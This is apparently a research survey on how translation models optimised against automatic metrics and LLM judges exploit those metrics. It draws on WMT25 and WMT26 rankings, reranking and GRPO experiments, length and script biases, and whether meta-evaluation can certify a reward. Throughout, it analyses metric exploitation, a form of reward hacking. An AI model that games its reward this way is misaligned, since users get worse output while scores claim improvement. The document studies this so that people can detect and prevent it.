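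AutoRank placed Shy above Gemini in all 14 language pairs, but the human raters did so in only two, Chinese and Korean. The Chinese result is uncertain because two raters' scores for the same Chinese translations had a correlation of only 0.23. Still, the raters placed Shy above GPT-4.1 in six pairs, and it was the best of the small open systems, so metric rewards had clearly not ruined its translations.

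The warning held for only some of the rerankers. Excluding Arabic, CommandA-WMT fell by an average of 2.5 places and Yolu and Laniqo by nearly four, while Claude 4 rose by four. In2x fell from second to 12th in Japanese. But Algharb rose by an average of two places and Wenyiil by slightly less than one, although both had declared MBR decoding and QE. So we can't predict how much the metrics overrate a team just from knowing that it reranks its output. The organisers' list doesn't give the metric, the pool size or the other safeguards each team used, and any of these could explain the difference.

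### Arabic: an error most of the metrics missed

In Egyptian Arabic, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.27. Shy, which ranked first by AutoRank, received an average human score of 3.2 out of 100, and Wenyiil, which ranked second, received 1.4. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that QE metrics would probably miss because they usually receive no label for the target language.

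Tuning cannot be the whole explanation. ONLINE-B, a public translation service, scored 1.7, and AyaExpanse-8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 2.0. Their developers probably never optimised for Egyptian Arabic, and the metrics failed to penalise output in the wrong variety of Arabic. Tuning on such a metric gives a developer no reason to correct the error and may further reward fluent standard Arabic.

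The organisers also tested the more familiar concern that a QE metric might give high scores to untranslated text. On average, CometKiwi-XL scored plain copies of the source well below the human references (0.23 against 0.55), and mixtures of the two fell in between.

### Trained metrics and language-model judges

The separate scores for English–Czech show which parts of AutoRank went wrong. These are five of the 19 systems, with MetricX scores closer to zero being better:

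| System | Declared method | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | metric rewards | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | none | 0.606 | 0.523 | −7.5 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| GemTrans | reinforcement learning | 0.636 | 0.596 | −5.8 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

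Laniqo beat Gemini on both CometKiwi and xCOMET, but human raters scored it nearly 23 points lower. The gap for GPT-4.1 was almost the same size.

The pattern holds across the full list. The first row below gives each metric's correlation with the human scores over all 19 systems. The second row covers only the nine systems for which the organisers list no MBR decoding, QE, preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

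| Systems | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | MetricX-24 | xCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Nine without a declared method | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The three trained metrics matched the human ranking fairly well for the nine systems but poorly for all nineteen. The two judges did equally well on both lists. This would be expected if most teams had optimised for trained metrics and few for judges, but it doesn't show that a judge would remain reliable if every team optimised for it. Nine systems is also a small sample, and the organisers list a single annotator for this language pair.

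### The same model with and without tuning

Two WMT25 entries allow a fairer comparison, because the organisers also tested the models on which the entries were based. CommandA-WMT is a version of Cohere's Command A with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Excluding Maasai, both versions were rated by people in seven language pairs. AutoRank ranked the tuned version higher in all seven, while the raters preferred it in all except Czech–German and Egyptian Arabic.

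In the Italian results, the metrics overstated a real gain. Tuning improved Command A's AutoRank from 8.4 to 2.6, well ahead of GPT-4.1's 4.5, but raised its human score only from 73.2 to 75.5, below GPT-4.1's 79.0. Command A was also one of the two judges in AutoRank, so the tuned version was scored partly by the model it was tuned from.

GemTrans, which added reinforcement learning to Gemma 3 27B, shows the same thing on a smaller scale. AutoRank placed it above the original model in all five language pairs where people rated both, and the human raters did the same in four. The exception was English–Czech, where GemTrans's scores rose on all three trained metrics, but its scores from the LLM judges hardly changed and its human score fell by 2.4 points. Both teams also trained on synthetic data, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the metric.

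Human scores also contain errors. A researcher with translation experience found that the official English–Serbian raters had failed to mark some non-existent words and had marked some correct passages as wrong. The researcher then re-rated 40 documents in nine versions. Gemini again scored best, with Shy, GPT-4.1 and the human translation close together. The researcher also counted the words in unusually idiomatic passages, which made up about 3.5% of the text for both Shy and Gemini, 4.2% for the human translation and 5.7% for GemTrans. At least in Serbian, reinforcement learning had not led these systems to use stiff, literal wording.

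### WMT26: people rate everyone

In 2024 and 2025, the organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. In 2025 they first took the eight best systems from the track for open models of up to 20 billion parameters, then added others by AutoRank until the list had about 18. The remaining systems' automatic positions became their official results.

Egyptian Arabic shows the danger of using metrics to choose which systems people rate. Command A was the last system from the unrestricted track to be selected for human evaluation, 0.1 points ahead of AyaExpanse-32B, and the raters then ranked it second among the machine systems. A slightly worse score from metrics that could not detect the right variety of Arabic would have excluded it, and nobody knows whether a similar system was among the 19 that people never rated.

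For 2026, the organisers dropped this step. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that there would be "no downsampling using automatic metrics", and WMT (2026) added that it would not release preliminary automatic results either. The likely reason is what happened in the two previous years. Rating every system in full would cost too much, so people rate all of them at first, and the organisers then use the human scores to sample the weaker ones "less and less", as WMT26 describes it. This makes the results less precise near the bottom of the ranking, where precision matters least. The organisers kept the right to remove obviously broken systems.

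The University of Amsterdam also changed its entry, from a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in 2025 to the tournament system described earlier, which involved no training, in 2026. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* concludes that learned metrics "completely fail" to rank the previous year's translations. Yet its evidence for producing candidates by repeated revision comes from COMET and MetricX scores of translations selected with CometKiwi. If learned metrics are that unreliable on strong output, this evidence is weak, although the test of repeated revision used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model whose errors may be easier to detect.

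### A judge as reward: North Small Translate

Cohere's WMT26 entry used no MBR decoding, but a language-model judge shaped its training at several points. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe the model, which has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them at a time. (Kocmi also organises the WMT competition, as the report discloses.)

The judge first filters the synthetic training data, accepting a translation only if it scores above 70 out of 100. It then helps build pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two translations:

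1. The model translates a text.
2. A judge marks the errors, and the text is dropped if there are none.
3. Another language model corrects them.
4. The last two steps repeat until no major error remains, or for at most ten rounds.

The original draft becomes the worse translation of the pair and the corrected one the better. Finally, the judge's score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. These are the average scores by a GEMBA judge on WMT25 texts in 14 languages after each stage:

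| Training stage | Score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuning for translation | 76.2 |
| DPO | 80.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge | 80.0 |
| Short second round of DPO | 81.8 |

Reinforcement learning was the only stage that didn't raise the average. It improved adequacy but made translations worse in a few languages with little data, which the report attributes to the judge's weakness in those languages. Cohere kept the stage and corrected the losses with a second round of DPO, at a lower learning rate, on the problem languages and skills. The average moved by only 0.1 points because the gains and losses partly cancelled out, so a developer who watched only the average might have missed both.

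All the evidence for the finished model's translation quality comes from automatic evaluation. On the WMT26 test set, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it scored 83.6, against 76.5 for Command A+, a general model built on the same foundation. On WMT24++, an older test set, it scored 80.6 under xCOMET, slightly below Command A+ at 81.0. Google Translate scored 80.8 under xCOMET on WMT24++, but only 68.2 under the GPT-5.6 Sol judge on WMT26.

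Kocmi and colleagues trust the judge more than xCOMET. On 24,000 segments that people had rated for Cohere, their judge prompt agreed with the raters on the order of 51.0% of pairs, and xCOMET on 44.9%. They also argue that WMT24++ has become too easy, so that xCOMET mostly reflects a preference for certain words. Human ratings support the claim that the test set is too easy, since raters found major errors in 15.8% of one strong system's WMT24 segments and in 24.0% of its WMT26 segments. But a model trained on one judge's preferences would also score well with another judge even if its translations had improved less than the scores suggest. Human ratings comparing North Small Translate with Command A+ would help decide between the two explanations. People did rate early versions and found problems with tone, formality and idioms, which Cohere then added training data to address.

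### A judge as yardstick: Hy-MT3

*Hy-MT3*, Tencent's report on its newest translation models, also prefers judges to trained metrics, which Tencent says struggle to tell strong models apart. Tencent used TransRubric both to measure progress and to guide development. On 5,000 real-world texts, the judge found mistranslations in 31.8% of the new model's outputs, down from 56.0% for its predecessor, and omissions or additions in 5.5%, down from 21.2%. If Tencent used the same judge to choose between versions of the model, part of this improvement may reflect the judge's preferences, even if Tencent never used it as a reward.

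TransRubric averages the scores of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of the translators being compared. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on general translation with 94.1 points, ahead of Kimi-K3.1-Pro with 92.1. A second judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked it fourth with 82.7, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 83.3. The second judge's gaps are too small to prove that DeepSeek scores its own translations too generously, but they are a reason not to rely on the first ranking. Hy-MT3's rank varies less between judges, since both put its largest version first among models that translate without step-by-step reasoning. On the WMT26 texts alone, both put it behind Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

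People rated the translations only for video games, where a broken tag can crash the program:

| Human evaluation of game texts | Hy-MT3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 89.6 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Wrong terminology | 0.08% | 0.54% | 0.27% |
| Wrong language | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.58% |

This is better evidence than another judge's score, but it is hardly independent, because the team behind the game *Honor of Kings* helped Tencent collect the training data and design the test. The result also covers only one field, which has its own demands on terminology and formatting. The evidence that Hy-MT3 makes fewer errors in general translation still comes from language models.

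## Which properties of a metric predict that it will be exploited

Automatic metrics overrated some of the WMT25 systems that used reranking but not others, and the teams' choice of metric may explain part of the difference. To find out what makes a metric easy to exploit, researchers first need a way to compare metrics with different scales.

### A measure of exploitability

A simple measure is the gap between the gain on the metric and the gain in human ratings, both in standard deviations, at a stated optimisation pressure p:

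$$E(p) = \frac{M_p - M_0}{\sigma_M} - \frac{H_p - H_0}{\sigma_H}$$

M is the average metric score and H is the average human rating, with the sign of any penalty flipped. The subscript 0 marks the baseline output. Each σ is the standard deviation over the baseline model's translations of the same source text.

Even harmless noise produces a gap. In the normal model, with a random sample as the baseline, exploitability E is (1 − r) m(n). A metric with r = 0.5 has an exploitability of 1.3 with 128 candidates and 1.6 with 1,024. For the metric with the hypothetical rare flaw in the theory section, the values are 1.8 and 4.1. Measuring at two pool sizes helps distinguish noise from such a flaw, because noise widens the gap slowly as the pool grows.

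Papers seldom publish the standard deviations, but a known difference in quality can replace them. In the 2021 English–German experiment, the distance from beam search to the second human translation can serve as the unit. For MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 and 1,000 candidates, the BLEURT scores and MQM penalties give

$$E = \frac{79.0-71.6}{75.6-71.6} - \frac{2.030-1.661}{2.030-0.388} = 1.85 - 0.22 = 1.63$$

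Selection raised the BLEURT score by almost twice the gap between beam search and the human translation, but in the raters' scores it closed about a fifth of that gap. The same calculation is impossible for BLEU, which scored the human translation below beam search.

Whether a metric appears exploitable also depends on who rates the translations and how. Popov and colleagues found that the same systems ranked differently under different rating protocols, and that machine translations now score higher than the human reference on accuracy, which is only one part of quality. A metric might look safe when raters judge accuracy but exploitable when they judge style.

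Under this definition, a bias can be exploited by selecting from a pool of candidates or training with GRPO only if it differs between translations of the same source. If a metric adds the same amount to every candidate for a source text, the ranking within the pool stays the same, and GRPO removes the added amount when it subtracts the group's average. Data filtering compares translations of different sources, so a bias that differs only between sources can still affect it.

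### Source or reference

A reference shows what language the translation should be in, roughly how long it should be and what it should mean. A QE metric has to infer all this from the source.

CometKiwi scores a translation against the source alone. In the ACES results that Amrhein and colleagues published for WMT23, it had a higher overall score than COMET-22 (18.0 against 13.5) and did better on mistranslations. But its tau for translations in the wrong language was −0.31, so it failed about 65% of those pairs, compared with 46% for COMET-22 and 15% for chrF. CometKiwi also failed just over half the pairs with untranslated text.

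Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can expose this weakness. In the Icelandic example from Tan and colleagues, the highest-scoring of 256 candidates mixed Chinese into broken Icelandic and scored 0.41. The highest-scoring of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

Tan and colleagues also reproduced MT-R1-Zero, a method that trains Qwen2.5 models by GRPO, with and without a reference-based part in the reward. These are the English–Chinese results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

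| Output | BLEU | MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one sample | 30.4 | −3.50 | 70.9 |
| Trained on CometKiwi-XL | 22.9 | −3.97 | 69.8 |
| Trained on CometKiwi-XL and BLEU | 34.3 | −3.50 | 72.0 |

Training on the QE metric alone made all three scores worse, and adding BLEU prevented that. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training on CometKiwi-XL alone lowered BLEU from 35.2 to 27.8 but raised xCOMET from 73.6 to 78.0. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether those translations improved.

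Human ratings from 2021 and 2022 also suggest that metrics without references are easier to exploit, since reranking with COMET-QE lowered quality while MBR decoding with COMET or BLEURT mostly didn't. However, MBR decoding also favours candidates that resemble the rest of the pool, which may explain some of the difference. Metrics that use references can be exploited too, as the universal translations for BLEURT showed. Using only the source is a good predictor of particular failures, above all output in the wrong language and copied text, but it does not make a metric more exploitable in every respect.

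### Gaps in the training data

A learned metric has no basis for scoring text unlike anything in its training data, and optimisation may produce such text. WMT ratings contain few translations unrelated to the source, because few systems submit them. Google therefore added synthetic examples of such failures to the training data of MetricX-24.

Training a metric on synthetic examples of bad translations helps only with failures the developers thought of. When Liu and colleagues used MetricX-24 to train translation models, it still gave high scores to added content and text in the wrong language. Synthetic data can even create a weakness, if Yan and colleagues are right that artificial training examples taught BLEURT to overrate hotel reviews.

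The best evidence that coverage matters comes from Amrhein and Sennrich, who partly repaired COMET by training it on synthetic number and name errors. Few other experiments have changed one property of a translation metric and measured the effect on the translations it selects.

### Length

Having too few examples of good translations can also bias a metric. *Penalizing Length* traces a bias in MetricX-24 QE to the scarcity of long, error-free translations in its training data. Longer texts usually contain more errors, so the network learned to predict errors in any long text.

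The paper tests for two effects. The first experiment lengthened professional translations from one segment to five, adding only correct text. On a scale from 0 to 100, MetricX-24 QE scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, depending on the language, and CometKiwi scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6. Scores from language models that mark errors also fell, by up to 13.5 points for Qwen3-8B. A filter based on any of these metrics would discard too many long texts. But the source grew along with the translation, so this result does not show which of two translations of the same source would score higher.

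The second experiment controls for quality. A language model rephrased long passages, and two professional annotators per language pair kept only the pairs of versions that both judged equal in quality, 1,759 in total. If a metric consistently scores one length higher on these pairs, a system can raise its score by changing length without improving quality. The table shows how often each metric scored the shorter version higher, averaged over ten languages, with ties counted as half.

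| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, marking errors | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, marking errors | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, marking errors | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With about 900 pairs in each direction, sampling error is under two points, too small to explain CometKiwi's preference into English or Gemini's preferences in both directions. The averages hide large differences between languages. For Japanese–English, CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 31 of the 34 pairs that differed by more than 20 tokens. For English–German, it scored the shorter version higher in only one of the eight pairs that differed by more than 60 tokens.

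A 60% preference between translations of equal quality could become much stronger in a large pool, as the preference for masculine forms did in the GAMBIT+ example. Nobody has shown this for length with human ratings, and other errors may outweigh the bias. Liu and colleagues trained a model on MetricX-24 with a language check, and it produced translations longer than the references even though the metric tends to favour short output.

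To counter the length penalty, *Penalizing Length* trains MetricX to predict errors per token, then multiplies the result by the length. This reduced the penalty on passages as they grew beyond three segments. It is less clear whether it also changes how the metric ranks two candidates of different lengths, which matters more for reranking. Giving the metric a reference also weakened the penalty but did not remove it.

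### Scripts and domains

A tokeniser trained on little text in a script splits words in that script into many small pieces, which may leave the metric with less information about meaning. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* tests this on 1,400 human-rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages. It rewrites both the translations and their references in Latin letters, which these languages normally don't use. The content stays the same, so the ratings should still apply.

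The rewriting shifted COMET-22's scores by an average of −15.1 points for Gujarati and +1.0 for Marathi. The score of one error-free Malayalam translation fell from 94.4 to 56.2. This shift makes comparisons between languages misleading, but it mostly cancels out within a candidate pool if all the candidates use the same script. The paper's main correction, COMET-QN, maps the scores for each language and script onto a common distribution. This raised agreement with human ratings over all languages and scripts from 0.300 to 0.399. COMET-QN keeps the order of scores within a language and script, so reranking with it would choose the same candidates as COMET-22.

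COMET also became worse at ordering translations within each language, which is more dangerous for optimisation than the first effect. Its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.629 to 0.240 for Tamil and from 0.651 to 0.460 for Malayalam. BLEURT's correlation fell less, and those of chrF and BLEU hardly changed. In Marathi, the translations with the least severe errors lost 3.7 points on average, while those with the most severe errors gained 2.6. The score of one translation that raters had given 0 out of 25 rose from 36.6 to 62.7.

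Rescaling scores cannot correct a wrong ranking, so the paper trained a second model to adjust the scores using data on how the tokeniser had split each text. On languages it had not seen, this model recovered 17% of the lost agreement on average, but it reduced agreement for Marathi.

Rewriting these languages in Latin letters is an extreme case, and nobody rated the rewritten texts. In the ordinary scripts, agreement with human ratings tends to be higher for the languages whose words the tokeniser splits most, with a correlation of +0.60 across the five languages. Five languages are too few to prove much, but the correlation is a reason not to treat the number of pieces alone as a warning sign. xCOMET and CometKiwi use the same tokeniser as COMET and may share the problem. The paper tested neither, and it did not use COMET to select translations.

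Unfamiliar domains could have a similar effect. A 2024 comparison led by Vilém Zouhar found that metrics trained on human ratings lost more accuracy on biomedical text than metrics trained without them. A domain-wide shift in scores would cancel out within a pool, but a loss of accuracy would not. Kovacs and colleagues found no clear pattern by domain in their human ratings of selected translations. So an unfamiliar domain is a good reason to distrust a metric's scores, but there is little evidence yet that selection exploits the metric more there. One possible remedy is to adapt the metric with translators' corrections, as *LocQE*, a paper in the WMT26 programme on Machine Translate, does for software and product texts.

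### Telling good translations from very good ones

Most test sets mix good and bad translations, so a metric can correlate well with human judgments by giving the bad ones low scores. Agrawal and colleagues reported in 2024 that metrics were much less reliable at comparing alternative translations of the same source, especially when all of them were good.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the spread of quality within a pool and e the spread of the metric's errors. Then

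$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{quality gain} = r\,s\,m(n)$$

Suppose r is 0.5 when s is 1, and the translation model then improves so that its candidates differ less, while the metric's errors stay the same size. With 128 candidates:

| Spread of quality, s | Correlation, r | Quality gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

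Halving the spread removes almost three quarters of the gain. The metric has become more exploitable without any new flaw, because the translations it compares are more alike.

In the human ratings of English–Japanese translations that Tan and colleagues collected, the same metric and pool size produced smaller gains for the three larger models than for the two smallest, which fits this account. How well a metric distinguishes among good translations is therefore one of the better-supported predictors of exploitation, but developers have to measure it on the output of the model they want to improve.

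WMT26 made this a separate task, in which metrics are used to find segments without errors. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an entry that uses GPT-5.4 as the judge. They chose its prompt by the probability that a randomly chosen error-free segment scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, and discarded prompts that did no better than CometKiwi-22 and xCOMET-XL by this measure. This test is closer to what selection requires than an overall correlation is. But the two segments are usually translations of different sources, so a metric can still improve its result by recognising easy texts.

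### Model size and the form of the judgement

Larger reward models were harder to exploit in the chatbot experiments of Gao and colleagues, but there is little evidence on this for translation. In *Penalizing Length*, the preference for shorter translations from English was 51.6% for the smallest version of MetricX-24, 53.8% for the middle one and 54.7% for the largest. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that size removes the bias. All three versions were trained on the same data, so a larger network may learn the same gap more precisely. The findings paper of the WMT26 evaluation task is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", though agreeing with raters doesn't show that a metric resists optimisation.

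A metric that must mark errors seems harder to exploit than one that gives only a number, because a translation must be free of specific faults to score high. But the metric can still miss faults, and a translation with no marked errors looks perfect. Training data filtered with xCOMET gave poor results for English–German, and the error-marking judges had their own length biases. Garland and Berger tried six main prompting strategies and chose one that asks for a score without a list of errors, partly because it was cheap. Nobody has compared what the same network selects when asked for a score with what it selects when asked to mark errors.

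Pairwise judgement has a better theoretical case. A judge that sees two candidates together can focus on their differences, and overrating one of them, by any amount, gives it only one win. The University of Amsterdam's test used a larger judge, so it could not separate this advantage from the effect of size. PEAR, the pairwise metric by Proietti and colleagues, could help separate the two. Learning from human preferences is not enough by itself. *Remedy* (2025) trains its metric that way, but the metric still often gave high scores to the drifting translations in CoDrift.

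### Whether correlation with people is a predictor

In the normal model, exploitability falls as correlation rises, so correlation must predict exploitability to some extent. But published correlations are seldom measured within candidate pools, and they are a poor guide to rare errors.

Repairing COMET hardly changed its system-level correlation, and correcting MetricX for length had almost as little effect on standard meta-evaluation. The corrected MetricX scored within 1.5 points of the ordinary version, although the two treated long passages differently.

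A very low correlation with translation quality is a useful warning that a metric will make a poor training objective. When metrics have similar correlations, though, correlation is a poor guide to which will be exploited more.

### What would settle the question

No study has compared enough metrics under equal optimization pressure to show which properties predict exploitation. The 2021 MBR experiment used five metrics on the same samples with expert ratings, and Kovacs and colleagues did something similar with newer metrics. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) compares several QE metrics at the same pool sizes and finds improvements with more than one of them, but it measures quality with BLEURT-20, which may share the QE metrics' errors.

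Five metrics are too few to test whether a property predicts exploitation. The correlation between the property and exploitability would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, and the metrics would also differ in many other ways. About 20 metrics would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6.

Comparing versions of a metric that differ in only one respect would help isolate the effect of each property. MetricX-24 comes in three sizes and can run with or without a reference, MetricX has ordinary and length-corrected versions, and COMET has original and repaired versions. Each version would select translations from the same candidate pools, at several pool sizes. Raters would then score the selected translations, along with random samples and greedy output, without knowing which metric had chosen each one. The pools should come from both a weak and a strong translation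 model and cover more than one script.

A reranking study would take considerable but not prohibitive effort. Under contrastive ESA, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21. If the difference between two translations is equally noisy, detecting a two-point change takes about 900 segments. Testing twenty metrics at three pool sizes would then take 54,000 ratings, or roughly 800 hours at the speed measured for contrastive ESA. The study would still not test the metrics as training objectives.

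| Property | How it leads to exploitation | Strength of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the source | misses wrong language and copied text | strong for these errors, weak in general | language check, or a reference-based metric in the reward |
| Gaps in training data | scores unfamiliar text arbitrarily | moderate; one repair tested under selection | add examples of known failures, and repeat as new ones appear |
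| Length bias | favours shorter or longer candidates of equal quality | strong that the bias exists, weak on its effect under selection | train on errors per token; check output length |
| Poorly handled script | orders translations less accurately | moderate for COMET on romanised text, untested under selection | different tokeniser or network; rescaling does not help |
| Unfamiliar domain | scores become less accurate | moderate for accuracy, weak for exploitation | ratings or corrections from that domain |
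| Poor resolution among good translations | noise decides between similar candidates | moderate to strong | test on the model's own output; pairwise judge |
| Small network | may learn cruder rules | moderate for chatbots, weak for translation | better data before a larger network |
| Single score | one extreme error can decide the choice | weak | pairwise wins or ranks from several metrics |
| Low published correlation | score barely follows quality | useful only when very low | measure correlation within candidate pools |

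## Whether meta-evaluation can certify a metric as a reward

No single property of a metric reliably predicts exploitation, so developers usually rely on meta-evaluation and choose as the reward whichever metric agrees best with human ratings. Whether that is enough depends on what they need the agreement to guarantee.

### What a certificate would state

A certificate for a reward would have to limit the harm that optimisation can do. Let H<sub>0</sub> be the average human rating of a model's ordinary output, and H<sub>p</sub> the average after optimisation at pressure p, such as the pool size. The certificate would state, with perhaps 95% confidence, that

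$$H_0 - H_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } p \le P$$

For example, a certificate might state that choosing from up to 256 candidates with a given metric lowers the ESA score of one model's English–German translations by at most 1 point. It has to name the translation model, the languages, the method and the highest pressure P (here, 256 candidates), because the results of earlier experiments depended on all of these. It need not require the metric's gain to match the gain in human scores, since MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 improved the translations despite an exploitability of 1.63.

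Meta-evaluation measures how well a metric agrees with human judgments on translations that were not optimized against it, and theory extends this only to slight optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee under which a correlation of 0.5 rules out harm only when the metric selects from a pool of at most five candidates.

### What the WMT evaluation tasks measure

The WMT evaluation task is the best-known regular meta-evaluation. In 2025 it tested metrics on scoring segments, marking errors and correcting them. Lavie and colleagues report that language models had strong system-level results, but that metrics had difficulty finding errors without marking too much else, and that no part of the task produced robust results across the full range of languages. In 2026 the task ranked metrics by their correlation with contrastive ESA scores, and language models led at segment level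 as well.

The raters in these tasks score the one finished translation per text that each team submits for its system. A reward has to score many samples from a single model, including ones that no team would submit. During training it also has to score texts that the starting model would hardly ever write.

Some submitted translations have already been through optimisation, which affects the results of meta-evaluation. In the 2025 English–Czech data, the trained metrics agreed much better with human judgements on systems without a declared tuning method than on the full list. Meta-evaluation can therefore detect exploitation once competitors have optimised for a metric, but not for a new metric that nobody has had the chance to exploit. A high rank may mean that a metric is robust, or only that few teams have optimised for it.

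The range of quality in the rated translations also limits meta-evaluation. The WMT26 sampling plan gives weaker systems fewer ratings, which leaves less evidence of whether a metric overrates bad translations, the most dangerous error when the metric is used for selection. Rare flaws that can decide which candidate is selected from a large pool will also seldom appear in the rated output.

### Agreement earned without judging the translation

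Part of a metric's agreement with raters may have nothing to do with the translation. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues introduced sentinel metrics to detect this. A sentinel is designed to lack information it needs to evaluate a translation properly. It receives only the source, only the reference or only the translation. If a sentinel scores well in a meta-evaluation, a metric can score well there without comparing a translation with its source.

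Suppose half the variance in human ratings over a test set comes from the difficulty of the source texts. A sentinel metric that takes only the source as input and predicts difficulty perfectly would then have a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the ratings, but it would give every translation of a given text the same score. Reranking with it would be no better than picking a translation at random. The model would also learn nothing from it as a reward in GRPO, because every candidate's score would equal its group's average.

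A sentinel that sees only the translation is more dangerous as a reward than one that sees only the source. Fluent translations tend to be better, so its scores could correlate with quality even among translations of the same source. But a model trained on it could return the same well-written sentence for every source. Comparing only translations of the same source, as DiIanni and Deutsch do, removes the advantage of a source-only sentinel but not that of a translation-only one.

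The choice of systems in the test set also affects which metric comes out on top. An MQM penalty combines adequacy errors with fluency errors. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure the balance between the two by how much each varies between systems:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{adequacy}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{adequacy}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{fluency}}^2}$$

If the systems' adequacy penalties have a standard deviation of 2 and their fluency penalties a standard deviation of 1, β = 4/5 = 0.8. Adequacy then largely determines the human ranking, and metrics sensitive to adequacy agree best with that ranking. A different set of systems could favour other metrics.

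Shayegh and Kazemi change β by giving the systems unequal weights, kept as close to equal as possible. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, versions of MetricX and xCOMET swapped ranks as β changed, even though the 15 weighted systems were equivalent to at least 14 equally weighted ones. On the 2024 English–German data, the order of the metrics hardly changed. They also found that removing systems at random changes the ranking of metrics, and that the balance of adequacy and fluency is not the main reason it changes.

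The balance between accuracy and fluency matters more when a metric is used as a reward than when it is only used to measure quality. A metric that ranked first on data with a high β may push a translation model towards accurate but stiff wording, regardless of what its users prefer.

### Human-written translations as a test

One might trust a metric further if it scores good human translations highly and responds properly when they are damaged, since this seems to avoid the limits of testing on machine output. But the test requires human translations to be a reliable standard, and they are less reliable than they used to be. Kim and colleagues, who built the REBEAL benchmark of damaged references, checked how raters had ranked the human translation in past WMT campaigns that used MQM.

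| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human translation | Its segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 42% |
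| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% |

(Two ranks mean the campaign had two human translations.) The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The 2023 Chinese–English result shows that its rank also depends heavily on the individual translator.

The human translation's rank also depends on the raters. Popov and colleagues compared one English–Russian human translation with seven machine translations, using three groups of raters and two scoring methods. The human translation ranked from first to fourth. In the linguists' separate ratings of fluency and accuracy, it came first for fluency, with 87.1 points to the best machine translation's 84.1. It came third for accuracy, with 80.8 points to the leader's 83.7.

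The same study shows that a metric can agree well with hurried raters and still miss most of the errors that careful readers find. xCOMET-XXL covered 81% of the errors that the WMT raters had marked, but only 33% of those the linguists had marked. The 81% partly results from how coverage was counted, because a segment with no human-marked errors counts as fully covered, and the WMT raters marked few errors.

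#### Damaged references

To build REBEAL, Kim and colleagues took post-edited human translations of 705 English segments into each of three languages (German, Chinese and Korean) and damaged them in seven ways, including typing errors, untranslated fragments, an added sentence, a reversed negation and swapped names. They then scored the same machine translation against the clean and the damaged reference. The test counts how often the damaged reference gives the higher score.

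Across the seven kinds of damage, this happened on an average of 7% of segments for MetricX-24, 8% for xCOMET and 15% for chrF and BERTScore. Kim and colleagues conclude that the learned metrics are more robust. But the averages for chrF and BERTScore come almost entirely from swapped names, where the reported changes in chrF look implausibly large. Without swapped names, the order reverses, with averages of about 1% for chrF and BERTScore, 4% for MetricX-24 and 5% for xCOMET.

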